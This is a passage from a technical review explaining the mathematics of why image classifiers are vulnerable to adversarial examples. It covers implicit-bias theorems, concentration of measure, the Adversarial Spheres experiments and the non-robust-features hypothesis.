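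What matters is the size of that part relative to the useful weights, which keep growing. In the line example, suppose that the off-line weights have a total length of 10 and the useful weight starts at 0. With the exponential loss, a common choice in such proofs, the useful weight is ln(1 + t) after t units of training. It grows this slowly because the loss gets flatter as the classifier becomes more confident. The tilt is then

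k = 10 / ln(1 + t)

The value of k falls to 1 after about 22,000 units of training but takes about 485 million units to reach 0.5, and each further halving of k squares the training time. If the off-line weights had started one tenth as long, k would already be 0.1 after 22,000 units, so this kind of fragility depends heavily on the starting weights.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) trace adversarial examples to these leftover weights. Haldar and colleagues accept that the effect can matter in practice, because real training stops after finitely many steps, but they object that it would disappear if training converged. Leftover weights also differ randomly between networks, so an attack that exploits them should not transfer.

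Their own explanation does not depend on the starting weights. It attributes fragility to the codimension, which is the gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions. In their model, the off-manifold weights of a converged network are a weighted sum of the clusters' small off-manifold offsets. On natural inputs, these weights only add a near-constant amount for each cluster, but an attacker can change the off-manifold coordinates directly. Networks trained on the same clusters learn from the same offsets, so such an attack could transfer between them.

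### Directions that training reaches slowly

Photographs vary a little in almost every direction rather than lying exactly on a flat surface, so gradient descent does adjust the off-manifold weights, but slowly. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* that this slowness makes networks fragile when on-manifold features alone can't separate the classes.

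The direction in which the data vary most limits the step size, because a larger step would overshoot there. If the data have standard deviation σ∥ along the manifold and σ⊥ off it, each step removes only about (σ⊥/σ∥)² of the remaining error in an off-manifold weight. When σ∥ is 100 times σ⊥, the off-manifold weights need on the order of 10,000 times as many steps as the on-manifold weights. Haldar and colleagues prove bounds of this form for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network.

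The delay does no harm if the on-manifold features separate the classes, because a classifier can be robust using those features alone. But suppose a small share of images from different classes overlap along the manifold and differ only in a faint off-manifold feature. The on-manifold weights soon bring the loss close to zero, so training looks finished while the weights for the faint feature are still far from their best values. On this account, adversarial training would speed up the learning of those weights because its perturbations add variation in the off-manifold directions. Even at full convergence, no classifier can withstand a change larger than half the distance between two images of different classes.

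A preprint of the paper reports large gains in robustness from longer training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, but accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks kept rising for up to 1,000 epochs. It rose faster with an approximate second-order method, which takes longer steps in directions where the loss is flatter. That method reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.3. The preprint cites 3.5% for an ordinary MNIST network attacked by Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of first-order training gave about 60% accuracy at 8/255. An ordinary network usually scores 0% at that budget, and an earlier adversarially trained network had scored 47%. Networks with batch normalisation gained nothing from the extra training.

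It would be remarkable if ordinary training alone beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the attack may have failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues point out that many defences have appeared more robust than they were because they made gradient-based attacks fail. Training for thousands of epochs can make a network so confident that the loss has almost no gradient for projected gradient descent to follow. An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as the one included in AutoAttack, would be a better test. Until someone runs such an attack, the convergence theorems are more credible than the size of the gains.

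The batch-normalisation result has several possible causes. Haldar and colleagues attribute it to a different implicit bias, which places all training examples at a similar distance from the boundary instead of making the smallest distance as large as possible. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2021) explains the technique's effect through non-robust features. Batch normalisation may also only have kept the slopes large enough for the attack to work.

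Gradient descent can approach the most robust classifier slowly even when no feature is faint. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network of two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. Once the neurons have specialised, each responding to one of the points, the boundary is at

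x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like ln(t), where t is the number of training steps. For almost all starting weights, the margin therefore falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to 1/ln(t). If the biases start at 0, as they often do, the boundary starts in the ideal place, moves away early in training and then slowly returns.

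In simulations, the numerator settled at 1 or more in about a tenth of the successful runs. Getting within 0.01 of the best margin then requires a denominator of about 100, which takes roughly e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, steps. But training reaches most of that margin much sooner. With a numerator of 1 and a step size of 0.05, the margin is about 0.9 after a million steps. In this tiny example, slow convergence reduces robustness somewhat but doesn't produce fragility close to that of image networks.

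### A large margin in the wrong space

Unlimited training would not solve the problem either. A theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describes where gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, eventually leads. It covers networks in which scaling all the parameters by one factor only rescales the output. Once the network fits the training set with a low enough loss, its parameters θ grow without limit, but their proportions approach those of a solution to

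minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Training tends towards small parameters that still give every example a score of at least 1 if its label yᵢ is 1, or at most −1 if its label is −1. Strictly, the theorem guarantees only a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the best solution.

For a linear classifier, small weights do mean robustness. An input with a score of 1 is 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the smallest weights put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training inputs. In the line example, the tilt would eventually disappear.

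That distance is Euclidean, however, and an attacker limited only in how much each pixel can change (an L∞ limit) can exploit this. Suppose two images of different classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 0.02 in each of the other 3,071. The boundary farthest from both in Euclidean distance weights each pixel in proportion to its difference. An attacker can cross it by changing each pixel by 0.018, which is less than 5/255. A classifier that used only the first pixel would withstand any change below 0.5. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that when a linear classifier's training includes the attack, gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin against L∞ perturbations. An earlier proof required steps that were exponentially small in √d.

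With two layers, small parameters no longer guarantee robustness, even in Euclidean distance. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example with d training inputs in d dimensions. Input i is √d in position i and 0 everywhere else, and each class contains half of the inputs. The table compares two networks for d = 3,072. Both have one neuron per input and score every training input exactly 1 or −1.

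| | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights of neuron j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Bias of each neuron | −1 | 0 |
| Second-layer weight of neuron j | yⱼ | yⱼ |
| Sum of squared parameters | 6,148 | 3,073 |
| Euclidean change that flips an input | at least 27.7 | at most 2.83 |

In the network with biases, each neuron responds to only one input, and a small change to an input affects only that input's neuron. Without biases, each neuron is exactly at its response threshold for all the other inputs. An attacker can move a positive input slightly towards all the negative inputs at once, so that 1,536 negative neurons each respond a little and together shift the score from 1 to −1.

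The biases that make the network robust also make its parameters large. In the network without biases, scaling up the first layer's weights and scaling down the second layer's to match lowers the sum of squared parameters from 3,073 to 111 without changing the scores. The same rescaling barely lowers the sum in the network with biases.

### The theorem on non-robust networks

Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient flow leads to fragile two-layer ReLU networks under these conditions:

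- Every training input has length √d, as it would if pixel values were of order 1.
- Each class makes up at least a share c of the training set.
- The inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. If q is the largest inner product between two of them, ignoring its sign, there are at most m = (d + 1) / (3(q + 1)) examples.

Every KKT point is then vulnerable to a single perturbation,

z = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with ‖z‖ at most of order √(d / (c²m))

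for a suitable η > 0. Subtracting z from any positive training input, or adding it to any negative one, makes the network misclassify it. Yet there is another two-layer network that fits the same examples and withstands any change smaller than a constant multiple of √d. For balanced classes, the trained network is therefore more fragile than it needs to be by a factor of order √m.

The proof uses the fact that each neuron's weights at a KKT point are again a weighted sum of training inputs. The sum adds positive inputs and subtracts negative ones if the neuron raises the score, and does the reverse if the neuron lowers it. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, subtracting z from a positive input reduces the signal to every neuron that raises the score and increases the signal to every neuron that lowers it. Some neurons that lower the score may be inactive at first, but their signal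 is only a limited amount below the activation threshold. A small part of the perturbation activates them, and the rest brings the score down to −1 or lower.

The perturbation depends only on the training set, so it would fool every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could reach from that set. This transfer between networks follows directly from the proof, but is hard to explain with memorisation or unconstrained tilt.

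The theorem holds for any labels, so it also applies to a network that memorises pure noise. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues gave random labels to up to about 31,600 random points on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, far more points than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the points ended up on the margin, meaning their scores were within 10% of the lowest. A single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of these. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

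This supports part of the memorisation account. Paleka and Sanyal suggested that networks fit wrong labels in a more harmful way than necessary, and here gradient descent memorises labels in a fragile way even though a robust way exists. But the theorem covers only attacks on training examples, while the puzzle is mostly about attacks on new images.

### Averages instead of clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs. Their data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and all the points in a cluster have the same, correct label. Given slightly more than k training examples (by a logarithmic factor), gradient flow finds a network that classifies new data well, however wide the network is. But a small perturbation flips the network's classification of new inputs, even though a robust two-layer network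 exists. This perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so networks trained on entirely different samples would share the weakness.

The data contains no label errors, so memorising them can't be the cause. The network isn't too small either. Bubeck and Sellke's law allows large networks to be smooth, but gradient flow does not find the robust ones. The result also doesn't fit the off-manifold account, because the perturbation runs along directions in which the cluster centres differ, so the 2024 paper by Haldar and colleagues treats it as an on-manifold attack.

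Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, explain what such a network learns. Suppose there are K clusters whose centres have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The neurons tend to learn just two directions, the average of the positive centres and the average of the negative ones, rather than each centre separately. Each centre points only weakly along its class average, so an attack slightly longer than 1/√K succeeds. A classifier that finds the nearest centre withstands attacks of length up to almost √2/2, half the distance between two centres. With 100 clusters, these two lengths are 0.1 and about 0.71.

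A rough comparison of parameter sizes shows why training favours averaging. Suppose the positive class has ten clusters, and define a neuron's size as the length of its first-layer weight vector times the size of its second-layer weight. Giving all ten cluster centres a score of 1 takes a total size of 10 with one neuron per cluster, but only √10, or about 3.2, with a single neuron pointing along the average of the centres.

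Min and Vidal proposed changing the neuron's output to

[max(0, w · x)]ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU without a bias. A larger p makes the output fall off faster as the angle between the input and the neuron's weights grows, so the averaged neuron has to be larger. Its size becomes 10^(p/2), about 32 when p = 3, while the total size of ten separate neurons is still 10. The two sizes are equal at p = 2.

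A year later, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that gradient flow finds a nearly optimal robust classifier for any p > 2, without training on adversarial examples. The proof follows the direction of each neuron as it grows from very small starting weights. It assumes that the clusters are tight and have equal numbers of training examples. In a simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the modified network with p = 3 was almost as robust as possible. An ordinary two-layer network, a four-layer network, a network with another common activation function and a linear classifier were all much less robust.

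In Min and Vidal's model, the classifier with the lowest possible error rate is also nearly the most robust one, which is strong evidence that the training objective is not always to blame for fragility. The fragility there comes from combining ReLU neurons with gradient descent. Sanyal and colleagues found that a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 was more robust than one trained on broader groups. Averaging could also explain this result, since separate labels would discourage a network from averaging over the classes in a group.

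### Data shapes that favour memorisation

Data on a sphere, as in Vardi and colleagues' theorem, are also particularly easy to memorise. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) shows how the shape of the data determines whether gradient descent can stay at a solution that memorises. With step size η, gradient descent can settle only at solutions flat enough that the curvature of the loss is at most 2/η, because at higher curvature each step would overshoot by more than the last.

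For two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss, they use this limit on curvature to limit the neurons:

Σₖ |vₖ| ‖wₖ‖ gₖ ≤ a bound set by the step size and the training loss

The factor gₖ includes the square of the share of training examples that activate neuron k. That square is 1/4 for a neuron active on half of the examples but one hundred-millionth for a neuron active on only one of 10,000, so the limit hardly constrains the second neuron. A network can use such neurons to memorise examples one at a time.

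When training points lie on a sphere, a flat cut can slice off a small cap containing just one of them, so every example can have its own neuron. Liang and colleagues construct networks that fit every label on a sphere exactly, and the loss around these networks is flat enough for gradient descent to stay there. If the data instead fill a few low-dimensional balls, a cut through the middle of a ball leaves many examples on each side, so a neuron placed there responds to many examples and tends to learn a pattern they share.

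For balls of dimension m, the gap between the training loss and the population risk shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. The exponent depends on m and not on the number of pixels. But the guarantee is weak, because with m = 10 it takes about 17 million times as many examples to halve the bound.

These results complicate the claim that training memorises examples because it ignores their geometry, since the same procedure memorises or finds shared patterns depending on how the data are arranged. Finding shared patterns does not necessarily make a network robust. Liang and colleagues did not study attacks, and small changes can still fool Frei and colleagues' networks on the same clustered data that they classify well.

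### From two layers to image networks

The theorems' conditions are very restrictive at the scale of real images. In 3,072 dimensions, two random inputs of length √d typically have an inner product of magnitude about 55. Vardi and colleagues' condition then allows only about eight training examples. A corollary applies the condition only to the examples on the margin, but nearly all examples were on the margin in their experiments. Frei and colleagues' condition allows at most nine clusters in 3,072 dimensions, even if the centres are exactly perpendicular and a typical point lies only 1 away from a centre of length 55. The simulations suggest that the effects also occur in cases the proofs don't cover, but they used only random points and artificial clusters.

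The theorems about KKT points also describe a limit that real training never reaches. Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰ and had to keep increasing the step size to get there.

Leftover starting weights can't be the general cause of adversarial examples, because convolutional networks are fragile too, and training can change their first-layer weights in every direction. The first layer processes small patches, so its updates are weighted sums of patches rather than whole images. A 3 × 3 colour patch has only 27 values, and patches from thousands of photographs vary in all 27 directions. Slow learning in directions of low variance could still affect these networks.

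Averaging is more likely to carry over to deep image networks. Min and Vidal's four-layer network was fragile on the same clusters as their two-layer network. In their 2024 experiments on real datasets, shallow networks with the modified activation were much more robust than ReLU networks. A photograph class such as "dog" plausibly contains many distinct clusters, but nobody has proved that deep image networks average over them.

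## Does high dimension make fragility unavoidable?

Some theorists have argued that fragility is unavoidable in high dimension, because almost every input lies close to an error or a class boundary, whatever the classifier. If so, better training could not remove fragility, as it could if training were the cause.

The theorems behind this argument are sound, but they assume that the data spread out over many dimensions, and image classes don't. By one estimate, the geometry of CIFAR-10 would allow over 93% robust accuracy under the standard limit on the size of the change. High dimension still makes aimed changes far more effective than random noise. Attacks also need a smaller change per pixel as images get larger, for reasons that remain unclear.

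### Concentration of measure

Suppose data points follow a Gaussian distribution in n dimensions, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A classifier is wrong everywhere beyond a flat boundary, and 1% of the points lie there. A point's distance from the nearest error depends only on its position along the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and the points follow a bell curve in that direction. The top 1% of a bell curve starts 2.33σ above the mean, so a typical point is about 2.3σ from the nearest error.

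That distance is the same in any number of dimensions, but other distances grow with the dimension. A typical noise vector in n dimensions has length σ√n. For n = 3,072 that is about 55σ, and two random points are about 78σ apart, so the errors are very close to almost every point by comparison.

Rearranging the errors would not help. According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) is the region of a given probability that stays farthest from the other points. If a classifier is wrong with probability μ, at least half of all points therefore lie within

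−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of many high-dimensional distributions to have nearly all their probability close to any region that isn't extremely small. Cutting the error rate increases the distance only slowly:

| Error rate | Largest possible median distance to an error | As a share of 55σ |
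|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7σ | 7% |
| 1 in a million | 4.8σ | 9% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 6.4σ | 11% |

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied this to random noise added to a single photograph. If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 and its boundary is flat, the clean CIFAR-10 photograph is 0.23 from an error, while the noisy copies are about 5.5 away from it. For most test images and most of the networks they tried, an attack found the nearest error at roughly the distance a flat boundary would predict. For example, one ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle". The prediction for the nearest poodle error was 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. (An attack free to aim for any class found an "indri" only 0.024 away.)

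So adversarial examples are about as close as expected from the errors networks make in heavy noise. But those errors need explaining too, since people are better at recognising noisy images. They are also hard to remove. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of up to σ = 0.15, it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. The formula implies that the error rate at σ = 0.1 must be below about 3 in 10 million for a typical noisy copy to be 0.5 from the nearest error. This helps explain why training on noise protects so little against attacks.

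### Adversarial Spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studied a dataset simple enough to analyse exactly. Its two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on another 20 million. They then ran an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, where the correct label never changes. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

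The bound for the sphere is almost the same as for the Gaussian, because each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. For a classifier with error rate μ, the average distance to an error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

In 500 dimensions this bound is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in 10 million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three designs and five sizes of training set, and measured them at several points during training. Wherever they could estimate the error rate, the distance was close to the bound. Errors and distance were related in much the same way in an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters as in a far simpler one. On this dataset, the networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed, so making them much more robust would require reducing their errors.

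A classifier with no errors at all is possible, however. One of the three designs, the quadratic network, squares the outputs of its hidden neurons, and its boundary is always an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

Here the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network classifies every point correctly if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of training points, it learned values in this range and had no adversarial examples on the spheres. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 values were outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. A random point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so values that are too high and too low cancel out, but an attacker can move the point towards the directions where α is outside the range.

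In another run on a million points, the quadratic network started from a perfect solution. Within 1,000 training steps it had developed adversarial examples, even though its average loss on test data kept falling. This run gives clearer evidence than Rajput's theorem does that lowering the average loss can make a classifier more fragile, at least on an artificial problem.

The errors here lie on the data manifold, like some of those that Stutz and colleagues found. But these spheres have 499 dimensions, far more than the estimated dimension of a CIFAR-10 class. When the researchers used fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, the bound for a 1% error rate would be about half the sphere's radius, which is not a small perturbation.

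On MNIST the gap between the networks and the geometric limit was wide. Gilmer and colleagues found a half-space that contained 1% of the digits and lay an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network raised that distance to about 5.0 with twice the error rate, so robustness improved even though ordinary errors increased.

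### Why heavy noise can miss the weakness

Random noise should in principle reveal a nearby error, but it takes a great deal of it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, consider an image at distance ε from a flat boundary and add noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ. The chance that the noise carries the image across the boundary is at most

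½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

As in the linear example, random noise has very little of its length in the direction of the smallest attack. If the noise is five times as long as that attack, the chance that it fools the network on a CIFAR-10 image is less than 1 in 10²⁷. If it is ten times as long, the chance is about 1 in 10 million.

Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and found adversarial examples for about 90% of test images. They then tested each of these images with 2,000 random perturbations. Only 2.6% of the images were misclassified at least once with noise up to five times as long as the smallest attack they had found, and 41% with noise up to ten times as long. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values, the figure was 2.5% even at ten times the length.

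The experiment confirms that noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples. But 41% is far more than a flat boundary allows. At a chance of 1 in 10 million per try, 2,000 tries would expose an error in about one image in 5,000. The gap may arise because real boundaries bend around an image, so that errors lie in many directions. The attack may also have overestimated the distance to the nearest error. If the true distance were half as long, the bound would rise to about 1% per try, and 2,000 tries would almost always be enough to find an error.

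The formula takes the distance ε as given, but Sutton and colleagues also describe data for which it has to be small. Their two classes fill balls of radius 1, whose centres could be only 0.1 apart. The balls then overlap almost completely, yet in 3,072 dimensions a flat boundary halfway between the centres is about 99% accurate, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any flat cut through its centre. Typical points are only about 0.05 from the boundary. Moving every point of one class by 0.1 turns that class into the other, so no accurate classifier could withstand such a change. Yang and colleagues found that image classes are well separated, which suggests that they don't resemble these balls.

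### Do real images concentrate?

Some theorems apply even to classifiers that make no errors. As *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises them, if one divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few parts of reasonable size, most points are close to another part. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a version for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If a classifier assigns less than half of all possible images to a class, the share of that class with no adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε is at most

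U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the class's maximum density. If the class were spread evenly over all possible images, U would be 1, and more than 99% of its members would be at most 1 away from an adversarial example. For comparison, two random points in the space of CIFAR-10 images are about 22.6 apart.

The theorem is useful only if U is modest, which means that the class can't be packed into a small volume. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tests this on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures made by ten AI image generators. The researchers shrank the images to between 32 and 96 pixels a side and measured the volume of a box around each class, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary. They express it as

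λ = −ln(volume) / n

For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96, so the typical width of the box (the geometric mean over all directions) fell from 45% to 5% of a pixel's full range. The other two datasets followed the same pattern. The values are rough because there were too few original images to measure a volume, so the researchers made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals.

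Even so, they are far too high for the theorem to guarantee anything about small changes. With λ = 0.80 and n = 3,072, U is at least e²⁴⁵⁸, and the guarantee only begins when ε reaches about 28, which is more than the distance between two random points. Because each class is packed into such a small volume, these theorems can't show that fragility is inevitable for such images. A class could still be fragile, because another class might be right next to it.

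*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) estimated how much fragility a dataset's geometry forces on a classifier with a given error rate. For CIFAR-10, it assumed a 5% error rate and searched for a half-space that contained that share of the images but had few others nearby. The best one contained 5.2% of the test images, and 6.3% were inside it or within 8/255 of it. A classifier that was wrong only in that half-space would have a robust accuracy of 93.7%. An earlier method, from *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), gave about 82%. The best robust accuracy in Bunzel's comparison is 75.28%, and an ordinary network's is 0%.

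Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of fragility on these benchmarks. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that the calculation ignores the labels. No learning method is likely to produce a classifier whose errors fill a half-space, so the limit for learnable classifiers may be much lower. This is a fair criticism of 93.7% as a target, but any lower limit would come from the labels and the learning method, not from high dimension alone.

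### Larger images are easier to attack

Although the theorems don't apply, the 2026 study found that fragility increases with input size. The researchers trained 192 networks on images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, using four designs and either ordinary training or one of three defences. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images a network had classified correctly. Between 64 and 400 pixels, the change needed fell about sixfold on the food images and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated ones, even for the most robust network at each size.

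Whether the attacks got smaller depends on the measure. The number of pixel values grew 39-fold, so the total Euclidean length of the attack increased, by a factor of between about 1.3 and 2.7. But enlarging two images also increases the distance between them by a factor of about six, so the attacks got smaller relative to the distances between images.

The networks may be part of the cause. *First Order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) proves that, for many standard designs before training, the combined sensitivity of the loss to all the pixels grows in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels. In its experiments, sensitivity still depended on image size after training, but less so with stronger regularisation (penalties that keep the network simpler or smoother).

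One setup in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* suggests that growth of the network's own input can't fully explain the fragility. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels first. With ordinary training on the seeds, the squared change needed to fool the model still fell almost fivefold between 64 and 256 pixels. The larger images gave the attacker more values to adjust but also contained more detail, so the test doesn't isolate either cause. The study leaves open whether the effect comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks.

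The researchers also tried to make the most robust networks output a particular wrong label. On average over the target labels, this took about two to four times the squared change of an attack that could aim for any wrong label. Almost every image therefore seems to be fairly close to every class.

### The set of images that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues offer a reason for this. Instead of the dimension of the input or of the data, they look at a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which they define as all the inputs that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9:

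{ x : p(class | x) > 0.9 }

To sample from the set, they start with an image of random static and adjust its pixels to raise the probability of, say, "cat" until it passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate the dimension of the resulting images. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

where vᵢ is the variance of the images along the i-th independent direction. It equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction and 3,072 if the variation is equal in all 3,072.

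For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. On ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class. The researchers argue that sets this large fill so much of the space that any image is close to all of them. CLIP's sets were similarly large, and its set for a string of gibberish was as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

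They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of differing robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, down to about 250 dimensions for the most robust. Starting images also had to change more to enter the lower-dimensional sets. In the most robust networks, a few classes had dimensions of around 100, and some samples from these classes were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, while the ordinary network's samples looked like static.

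The correlation is clear, but it doesn't show that high dimension causes fragility. The study compared existing networks rather than changing the dimension and then measuring robustness. Adversarial training could have lowered the dimension and raised the robustness separately.

The sampling method could also produce the correlation by itself. A million images of pure static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and 131,000 at ImageNet's, almost exactly the values for the ordinary networks. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the static, so its samples are still almost pure static and have nearly the same dimension. A robust network requires a large change, which replaces more of the static with something the samples have in common. The measured dimension may therefore largely reflect how far an image has to move to change the network's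 answer, which is close to what robustness means.

The threshold of 0.9 adds to the problem. Robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70% on natural test images, so their sets leave out many ordinary photographs of the class. Reaching 0.9 is harder for these networks than for ordinary ones, which often exceed 95%.

Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid of dimension d at a random place in the space. As d rises to 3,072, the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still four times the length of the largest change the standard budget allows. The model therefore shows that higher-dimensional sets are closer, but not that they are close enough for an adversarial example.

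A better test would be to penalise the size of these sets during training, without using adversarial examples, and see whether robust accuracy rises.

### People see in high dimension too

A person looking at a CIFAR-10 image receives the same 3,072 values as the network, yet the perturbations that fool ordinary networks don't fool people. If high-dimensional input made every accurate classifier of natural images fragile, human vision would be fragile too.

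One possible reply is that people have adversarial examples too, but nobody can find them because an attacker can't compute the slopes of a brain as one can for a network. The experiments with brief exposures give this a little support, and Salvatore and colleagues claim only that "at least the perturbations that fool neural networks" do not fool humans. But the measurements on CIFAR-10 leave room for a far more robust classifier than any ordinary network, so there is little need for this reply.

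The objection is weaker against Ford and colleagues, whose argument depends on the error rate as well as the dimension. People make fewer mistakes on noisy images, so the same geometry allows them to be more robust. Something other than dimension must still explain why networks have a higher error rate.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that human concepts are low-dimensional even though the input isn't. Their evidence is the dimension of natural photographs, but people recognise much more than those. People still see a cat when faint static is added to a picture of one, whichever of the 3,072 values the static changes, so the set of images they would call cats extends in every direction too. The difference between people and networks therefore can't be only one of dimension, and has more to do with which images each classifies as a cat. An ordinary network confidently classifies pure static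 with a faint pattern added as a cat, but a person would not.

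## Are adversarial perturbations made of real features?

A faint pattern that makes a network classify pure static as a cat may also occur in real photographs of cats. According to the non-robust-features explanation, networks learn such patterns in ordinary training because the patterns predict the label, and an attacker fools the network by reversing them.

The best evidence that adversarial perturbations contain real features is that networks trained on adversarial images with the wrong labels learned to classify ordinary images. Memorisation alone can't explain this. But the experiments don't show how much of an ordinary network's fragility comes from these features.

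### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They shift and scale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is

- ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ
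- γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful feature is correlated with the label. A feature is γ-robustly useful if this correlation is still at least γ after an attacker has changed every image in the most damaging way allowed. A non-robust feature is useful but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the label. If the attacker can lower y · f(x) by 0.2 on every image, the correlation falls to 0.3 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower y · f(x) by 0.8, the correlation becomes −0.3 and the feature counts as evidence for the wrong class.

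Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted vote of features, sign(b + Σ w_f · f(x)). The ordinary loss falls whenever the vote matches the labels better, so training gives weight to useful features, whether or not they are robust.

### Ten thousand weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed artificial data on which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. In one version, each input has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones:

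- The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y the rest of the time.
- Each weak feature follows a bell curve with mean 0.03y and variance 1, independently of the others.

A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

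An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class moves the mean of this average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average is then wrong 99.9% of the time, although each weak feature moved by only 6% of its natural spread.

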